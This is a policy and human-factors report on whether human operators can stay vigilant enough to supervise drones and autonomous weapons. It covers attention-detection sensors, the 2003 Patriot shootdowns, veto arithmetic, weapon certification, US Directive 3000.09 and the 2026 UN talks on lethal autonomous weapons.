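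Neither this experiment nor Boyer's shows that the method could work minute by minute on a quiet drone shift.

### Test probes

A system could also test the operator directly, for example with a brief question about the scene or a simulated engine reading. A correct response is better evidence of attention than a steady heartbeat, provided the operator can't respond from habit.

A probe shows only what the operator was doing at that moment. If probes come every 20 minutes, a ten-minute lapse has a 50% chance of including one. More frequent probes would catch more lapses, but Bodonhelyi and colleagues warn that they can disrupt the task. They may also bring the operator's attention back, which is useful but makes it hard to tell how long the lapse would have lasted.

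Probes may therefore be most useful for checking other sensors. If an eye tracker flags an operator who then answers several questions correctly, its threshold is probably wrong for that person. A squadron could also ask questions at random times when no sensor has raised an alarm, to find out how many lapses the sensors miss.

### New people and long sessions

Testing a detector on the same people it was trained on can greatly overstate how well it works. Bodonhelyi and colleagues analysed 14 datasets on mind wandering during learning and similar laboratory tasks. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random off-task moment higher than a random on-task one, so guessing gives 50%. For one EEG dataset of 14 people, the original researchers had reported an AUC of 87.6% using data from the same people for training and testing. On people left out of training, the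 best result was 59.1%.

Even that comparison is rough, because Bodonhelyi's team set aside only about a tenth of the people in each dataset for the final test, which probably meant one or two people here. Their best EEG result on new people, an AUC of 89.1%, has the same limitation, since that dataset had only 12 people.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues used a dataset of facial video, gaze and bodily signals recorded during an hour-long lecture. They found that combining these signals did not improve detection over using them separately, although the original researchers had found that it helped.

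Two recent projects tested large EEG models pretrained on brain recordings from many sources. Both used recordings of 21 people in a driving simulator, about two hours per person. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) left the main part of each model unchanged and tested it on new people. Most models had an R² near zero or below, meaning they did little or no better than guessing the average. *CSBrain* (2025) improved on the best earlier large model by 5.6 points of R², but its final test included only four people.

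Both projects estimated eye closure, so even perfect estimates would mostly help detect sleepiness, which a camera can measure more directly. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) instead used reaction time, measured as how quickly drivers corrected a drifting car. The method adjusts to a new driver as data come in, so it needs no personal recording beforehand. However, the researchers left out sessions with fewer than 50 examples of either alertness or drowsiness. A real shift may contain very little of one state, which makes false alarms a bigger problem.

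| Study | What the researchers measured | New people | Length of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniEEG-Bench* | Eye closure while driving | Yes | About 2 hours |
| *CSBrain* | Eye closure while driving | Yes, four in the final test | About 2 hours |
| *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection* | Reaction time while driving | Designed for them | 90 minutes |
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues | Reported mind wandering | Yes | About an hour in the lecture dataset |
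| *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* | Changes after a tiring task | No detector tested | Two 15-minute drives, an hour apart |

All of these sessions were much shorter than an eight-hour shift. Over a full shift, signals can change for reasons unrelated to attention, such as a meal, a cup of coffee or a loose electrode. They also may not move steadily in one direction. In Roy's experiment, alpha activity rose after the first 40 minutes and fell after an hour, so a threshold set early in a watch could be wrong later.

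The equipment also has to keep working. On the real railway, vibration disconnected some sensors and too many wireless devices interfered with one another, leaving blink data for only three of the six drivers. A ground control station doesn't shake like a train, but sensors there have much more time to fail over eight hours.

Information about the shift could make up for some of these weaknesses. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a dissertation on healthcare and driving, found that a combination of context and several bodily measures predicted vigilance best. For a drone crew, the context could include recent sleep, the time of day and the time since the last event. A system might then give a long blink more weight at 4 a.m. than at noon.

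### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector checks an operator every minute of a 480-minute shift. It catches 80% of disengaged minutes and wrongly flags 10% of engaged ones. The usefulness of an alarm then depends heavily on how often the operator disengages:

share of alarms that are true = 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)),

where p is the share of minutes in which the operator is disengaged. The table compares 10%, close to the distraction rate among Mkrtchyan's students, with the 44% among Hart's volunteers.

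| Result over one shift | 10% disengaged | 44% disengaged |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 38 | 169 |
| False alarms | 43 | 27 |
| Disengaged minutes missed | 10 | 42 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 86% |

More than half of the alarms are false when the operator is attentive. Most are true when the operator is distracted, but they come about every two and a half minutes, which is too often to respond to each one separately. A detector that was right only 62% of the time in both states, the overall accuracy in the drone piloting study, would do much worse, giving about 30 true alarms and 164 false ones for the attentive operator.

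One solution is to require several flagged minutes, such as four of the last five. If the detector's errors were independent from minute to minute, this rule would wrongly flag an engaged operator about once in five shifts and would detect an operator who had been disengaged for all five minutes 74% of the time.

Real errors, however, would often persist. Glare on glasses that causes one false reading may cause ten in a row. Waiting also makes the system useless against short lapses, and a brief event can easily occur during one.

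*Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model* (2014), an early project for combat drones, combined readings more formally. A hidden Markov model estimates a state that nobody can observe directly, such as an operator's vigilance, and accounts for how likely that state is to continue. It can give less weight to a single odd reading, but it still needs realistic examples of attentive and inattentive operators.

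### What should happen after an alarm

The weaker the evidence that an operator has disengaged, the less disruptive and easier to reverse the system's response should be. After a few minutes of possible disengagement, a quiet sound or short question would do little to disturb an operator who was paying attention. It would also avoid the main fault of the timed chimes, which sounded whether or not anyone had looked away.

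*A BCI Based Alerting System for Attention Recovery of UAV Operators* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built to alert a drone operator when EEG suggests inattention, but the study tested too few people for statistically significant results. In an experiment by Hinss (*Soutenance de thèse de Marcel HINSS*), visual alerts without an explanation did not seem to help people switch between tasks. An alert that tells the operator what to do, such as "Check the oil pressure", is therefore likely to be more useful than a flashing border.

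An extra task triggered by sensors, as in St. John and Risser's experiment, is a reasonable next step if the operator can do the task safely. An operator watching a door could instead hand over to a colleague for a few minutes.

A full handover needs stronger evidence, such as repeated alarms and a missed probe. Performance can drop just after a handover, so replacing an attentive operator because of a false alarm could cause the lapse the system was meant to prevent.

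The software could also adapt to the operator's mental state. Singh, Roy and Carvalho Chanel, in *Towards Multi-UAV and Human Interaction Driving System Exploiting Human Mental State Estimation*, explore ways to use estimates of that state when one person works with several drones. If the operator seems disengaged, the software could postpone a route change that needs careful checking, or keep a drone circling until someone confirms the next step.

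Holding back is not always safe, since a circling drone uses fuel. In Roy's simulation, a drone that was low on fuel continued its mission unless the operator ordered it home, and could crash if nobody answered. Sending it back automatically would be a better default. Designers should choose such defaults because even a good detector will miss some lapses.

Letting automation take over more of the work would help if the pilot were asleep, but a bored pilot would then have even less to do and might disengage further. The software needs to distinguish sleep from boredom before it takes work away or gives some back.

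### Who gets to see the data

Crews have good reason to worry about a system that records their eyes, heartbeat or brain activity all day. A commander could use the data to discipline them or compare them with colleagues, and the heart recordings might reveal a medical problem. Crew members who fear this may try to look attentive, perhaps by keeping their eyes fixed on the screen, which would make the detector less accurate.

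The train drivers rated overall comfort 3.85 out of five, with the eye-tracking glasses lowest at 3.55. Those are fairly good scores, but they followed sessions of about two hours in a research study, so they don't show whether the drivers would agree to wear the equipment every day for an employer.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested federated learning, which would reduce the risk by training a shared model without collecting everyone's raw recordings in one place. A squadron could also show alarms only to the crew, delete the recordings after each shift and prohibit their use in performance reviews. Crews should help write these rules before the trial begins, because they know best how a supervisor might misuse the data.

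Accident investigations need a separate rule for interpreting flags. With the detector in the example, a pilot who was fully engaged for the ten minutes before a crash would have about a 65% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. An investigator who knew only about the flag could easily mistake it for evidence that the pilot had stopped paying attention.

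## Can a human supervisor be relied on to stop an autonomous weapon?

A human supervisor would probably stop some mistaken attacks, but not reliably enough to be the main protection against them. Boredom is only part of the problem. Published accounts of how US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 describe crews who acted on incorrect information on their screens.

Suppose an armed drone patrols a road for eight hours and attacks anything that its software classes as a rocket launcher. Before each attack, the supervisor has 30 seconds to press a stop button. The argument against relying on that button has five steps:

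1. The weapon attacks unless someone stops it.
2. It seldom makes a mistake.
3. People are bad at watching for rare events.
4. When a mistake comes, the supervisor has little time to act.
5. The power to stop the weapon is therefore weak protection.

### How well the steps hold up

Whether a launch needs human approval depends on how the crew has set the weapon. The Patriot, a US Army system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles, has one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which it launches by itself. A crew that loses track of the mode may think the system will not fire until someone approves the launch.

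Whether mistakes are rare depends on what one counts. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US military. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, so mistakes per flight were extremely rare. But the board counted only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, so by these figures two of 11 engagements, or 18%, hit a friendly aircraft. An operator who carefully checked every engagement would have had few to examine and good reason to be suspicious, but one watching all the tracks on the screen for a misclassified aircraft would have been looking for a rare event, as Mackworth's observers were.

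The drone simulations give the third step some support, although detection did not decline in all of them. Most tested whether people notice something, but a weapon can sound an alarm before each attack, which leaves the supervisor to judge whether the software is right. The students in Wohleber's study had a similar job, and their accuracy on the harder task still fell. An alarm therefore helps a supervisor who has looked away, but not one whose judgement has got worse.

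The fourth step varies most between weapons. Freedburg (2017) blames deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets on operators who couldn't switch quickly enough from monitoring the computer to directing it. A battery under missile attack can't get more time, but a drone following a truck can often circle until the supervisor answers. The 30 seconds in the example are a design choice, and a longer wait might require little more than extra fuel.

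The conclusion holds for some weapons more than others. Reliability is also a matter of degree, because a supervisor who stops a minority of mistaken attacks still saves lives.

### The veto in numbers

A supervisor who stops a mistaken attack has to be attending, recognise the mistake and act in time. If each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage, then

share of mistaken attacks stopped = attending × recognising × acting in time.

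The MIT volunteers gave the screen at least part of their attention for about 56% of their four hours. If a supervisor did the same, recognised 80% of mistaken attacks while attending, and acted in time on 90% of those, the supervisor would stop about 40% of all mistaken attacks (0.56 × 0.80 × 0.90), and the other 60% would go ahead.

| Situation | Attending | Recognising | Acting in time | Stopped |
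|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 56% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| An alert restores attention completely | 100% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| No alert, but a clearer display | 56% | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| An alert, but much less time | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any weapon. The 56% comes from volunteers who could read and use their phones, and the other two percentages are invented. Replacing the 56% with 88%, the attention level of Mkrtchyan's students, would change the result in the first row to 63%.

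The alert in the second row improves only the first factor. More than a quarter of mistaken attacks still go ahead, because the supervisor sees the target but misjudges it or decides too late. In the last row, the shorter response time cancels the alert's whole benefit.

Even the second row may be optimistic, because someone who has just looked up from a phone doesn't know what happened in the previous ten minutes. Suppose the alert gets the attention of the inattentive 44%, but they recognise only 60% of mistakes and act in time on 70% of those. Supervisors would then stop 59% of mistaken attacks overall (0.56 × 0.72 + 0.44 × 0.42). An alert that sounded only for mistaken attacks would be far more useful, but software that could identify those attacks could hold fire instead.

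Supervisors can also stop attacks that were correct. Suppose the weapon makes 10,000 attacks, ten of them mistaken, and the supervisor stops 40% of the mistaken ones and 2% of the rest. That gives four justified vetoes and about 200 unjustified ones. A commander who reviewed the vetoes would find that 98% were unjustified and might tell the supervisor to interfere less. Supervisors could also learn to interfere less on their own, much as Craig's observers learned to report fewer signals.

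### Two aircraft over Iraq

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot had classed the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's friend-or-foe identification equipment was not working, and the battery lacked the communications to get a fuller picture from other units. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

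Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, not intending them to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired.

The two cases therefore test different kinds of control. The people who shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire, and they decided wrongly. In the F-18 case, the system fired by itself once the launchers were ready, which is closer to having a human on the loop. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), a Washington research institute, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

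John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and other air defence systems for decades and led the Army's internal work on the problem. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that much of the fault lay with the Army, which had automated Patriot without working out what would be left for the operators to do, and had encouraged them to trust the system. Crews practised routine drills, which taught them to follow the system's recommendations but not to recognise when those were wrong. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

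Army leaders also worried about vigilance. One general compared the job to 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic, a remark Hawley has often repeated. That may describe air defence fairly, but it doesn't explain the Tornado's loss very well, because the war was only days old and the crew was expecting missiles and, if anything, was too ready to see one.

### Vigilance, trust, training and time

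A mistaken attack that nobody stops can look the same in the records whatever the reason, but different failures need different remedies.

| Failure | What the supervisor does | Evidence from the Patriot cases | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Isn't attending when the attack begins | Weak, because the crews acted on what they saw | Shorter watches and alerts |
| Misplaced trust | Sees the target and assumes that the software is right | Strong, because the Army taught operators to trust it | Showing operators when the software tends to be wrong |
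| Poor training | Looks carefully but can't tell that it is wrong | Strong, especially for the Tornado | Practice with realistic false alarms |
| Lack of time | Would reach the right answer too late | Strong for the Tornado, with about a minute to decide | A longer delay or an earlier decision |

The failures also reinforce one another. A crew with a minute to decide and no other source of information will find it hard not to trust the display. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have known which reading to check first, and so needed less time.

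Keeping a person in the loop would not remove most of these problems. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence, discusses the Patriot cases alongside three in which crews shot down airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukrainian flight PS752 in 2020. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, killing 290 people. Some of the crew thought the airliner was descending towards the ship, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing. The captain had to authorise the attack, but this did not prevent it because he shared the mistake.

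### Objections to any veto

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks weapons by how much deliberation they leave to a person. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he rejects letting software select a target and giving a person a limited time to veto the attack, because the deadline encourages people to accept the machine's choice and leaves no time for doubt.

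Sharkey also objects on legal grounds. International humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. If the supervisor only has a veto, the attack goes ahead when they are in doubt and do nothing. That would be a problem even if people could stay alert indefinitely. Designers could make the software hold fire when its confidence is low, but this wouldn't help if it misclassified a bus as a rocket launcher with high confidence.

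The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants limits that apply before anyone has to intervene. Its proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A house that fighters are using may be a lawful target, but an autonomous weapon could not choose it, because the house is a military objective by its use, not by its nature. The ICRC still wants human supervision as well, and has called for effective supervision and timely deactivation since 2021.

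Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaigners, goes further, telling governments that they should "reject the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control over the use of force. A more attentive supervisor or a more accurate weapon would not satisfy those who object on principle to a machine deciding to kill. The vigilance evidence helps them show that a token supervisor does not provide meaningful control, but it can't settle whether letting a machine make that decision is wrong.

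### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings, who led the MIT research on drone operators, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that because people are fallible, "meaningful human certification" should replace meaningful human control. Before using an autonomous weapon, a military would have to show through rigorous testing that it does better than people would in similar circumstances.

The veto calculation gives this argument some force. The number of mistaken attacks that go ahead is

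attacks × error rate × (1 − share stopped).

If an autonomous weapon makes 10,000 attacks, one in 1,000 is a mistake, and a supervisor stops 40% of the mistakes, six mistaken attacks go ahead. Halving the error rate would leave five even without a supervisor, and fatigue would not make the software less reliable in the sixth hour of monitoring.

The error rate is hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Those trials must also resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft had passed years of testing, but they were then used in skies crowded with coalition flights. An enemy who learns how the software recognises a target can also make another object look like one.

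A military can both certify a weapon and have a human supervise it. In its strongest form, Cummings's position is about which of these safeguards to rely on. A military that expects the supervisor to catch errors may accept a less reliable weapon. If it had to justify the weapon as though nobody were watching, any attack the supervisor stopped would be an added benefit.

### The case for keeping a supervisor

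Defenders of human-on-the-loop control argue that a ship facing several missiles at once may not survive the delay if a person has to approve each shot. Holding fire can also be deadly. In 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging an Iraqi Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died. Letting the machine fire while a person watches is a compromise between the dangers of firing and of holding fire, and it is most defensible where the targets are missiles.

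A supervisor may also have information that the software lacks, for instance that friendly aircraft are due back within ten minutes. This is a reason to give supervisors a wider view of the battle, which the crew that shot down the Tornado badly needed.

The strongest argument for relying on a human supervisor is about repeated faults. A human soldier's mistake usually ends with one attack, while a software fault can recur in every weapon that runs the same program. If a supervisor has a 40% chance of stopping each mistaken attack, and the chances are independent, the probability of stopping at least one of the first three is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The supervisor could then shut the whole system down. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a supervisor who misses the first mistake because the display looks convincing will probably miss the second for the same reason. Even after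 people know about a failure, they may not prevent the next one, as the loss of the F-18 ten days after the Tornado showed.

Scharre, who has written widely on autonomous weapons, suggests judging them partly by how much damage they can do before a person regains control. A weapon that attacks every 30 seconds could make ten attacks while a distracted supervisor takes five minutes to notice a fault. Requiring it to stop after two attacks and wait for permission to continue would prevent the other eight, even if nobody was watching.

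### Putting the judgement before the launch

That limit is an example of control by planning. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argued in 2019 that people already exercise much of their control over force during the targeting process, before anyone releases a weapon. Staff study the target, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon and a time. They can do this by day, with colleagues checking their work, whereas a supervisor at the end of a quiet watch may have only 30 seconds to decide.

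Planners could limit the drone to attacking one type of launcher, on a five-kilometre stretch of the road, within a one-hour window and no more than twice. They could also require a person to approve each target, so that a lapse of attention would delay an attack instead of allowing it.

The longer a weapon stays in the air, the more likely its plan is to be out of date. If civilians have a 1% chance of entering an empty area in any given minute, the chance that they have arrived is about 10% after ten minutes and 84% after three hours. A planner who was right at launch would then be relying on the software or the supervisor to notice them. Short missions reduce that dependence but give up the endurance that makes these drones attractive.

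Limits set on an autonomous weapon before launch protect better against lapses of attention than a supervisor does, but a supervisor can respond better to events nobody foresaw. The case for such limits is strongest when they reduce the number of hurried decisions a supervisor has to make.

### What US policy requires

US policy doesn't require a supervisor to approve or watch each attack by an autonomous weapon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they can exercise that judgement when they decide where and when to use the weapon.

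Under the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator can override. The weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Developers must test it in realistic conditions and give operators an interface they can readily understand.

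The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. It exempts some human-supervised weapons, mainly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack. The exemption covers only weapons used against "materiel" targets, such as incoming missiles, not people.

The exemption makes sense where a few seconds' delay could be fatal. But in 2003 the Patriot, a defensive system with human operators, shot down two aircraft that it had misclassified as missiles. Restricting a weapon to materiel targets doesn't protect the people inside an object that the software has misclassified. Having a supervisor is therefore a poor reason to relax the review, though the urgency of the threat may be a better one.

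### What the UN talks agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. On 4 September 2026, their expert group adopted a set of possible elements for a future agreement. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the central definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

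Adding a supervisor would not take a weapon outside that definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the test is what a system can do, not its intended purpose. A weapon that can attack unaided can still do so while someone is watching. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have chosen and a class of targets from which the system selects. Sending a weapon to find any launcher on the road would fall into the second group.

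In the same article, the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that the parts of such a system may change from one attack to the next, as different sensors and software feed the same weapon. That would make supervision harder, since an operator can't easily learn the usual errors of a system that keeps changing.

In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft which negotiators later revised, the expert group provisionally agreed that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary for complying with the law. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so a state could meet that provision without relying on a supervisor.

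The draft also called for training, understandable interfaces, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. These address poor preparation and misplaced trust, but the draft contained nothing on how long a supervisor can stay attentive or on testing people under real watch conditions.

The final text refers to "control and human judgment", and governments disagree about how much control that requires. Turkey stated for the record that the wording does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wanted each state to decide the forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. Austria regretted that a few delegations had secured deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Another United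 Nations transcript shows that a delegate from Panama had called the paragraphs on human control the heart of the discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes an earlier consultation at which one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow for such control.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, though it thought the report understated states' progress. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening those negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement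 by the conference's midpoint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stricter rule on supervision.
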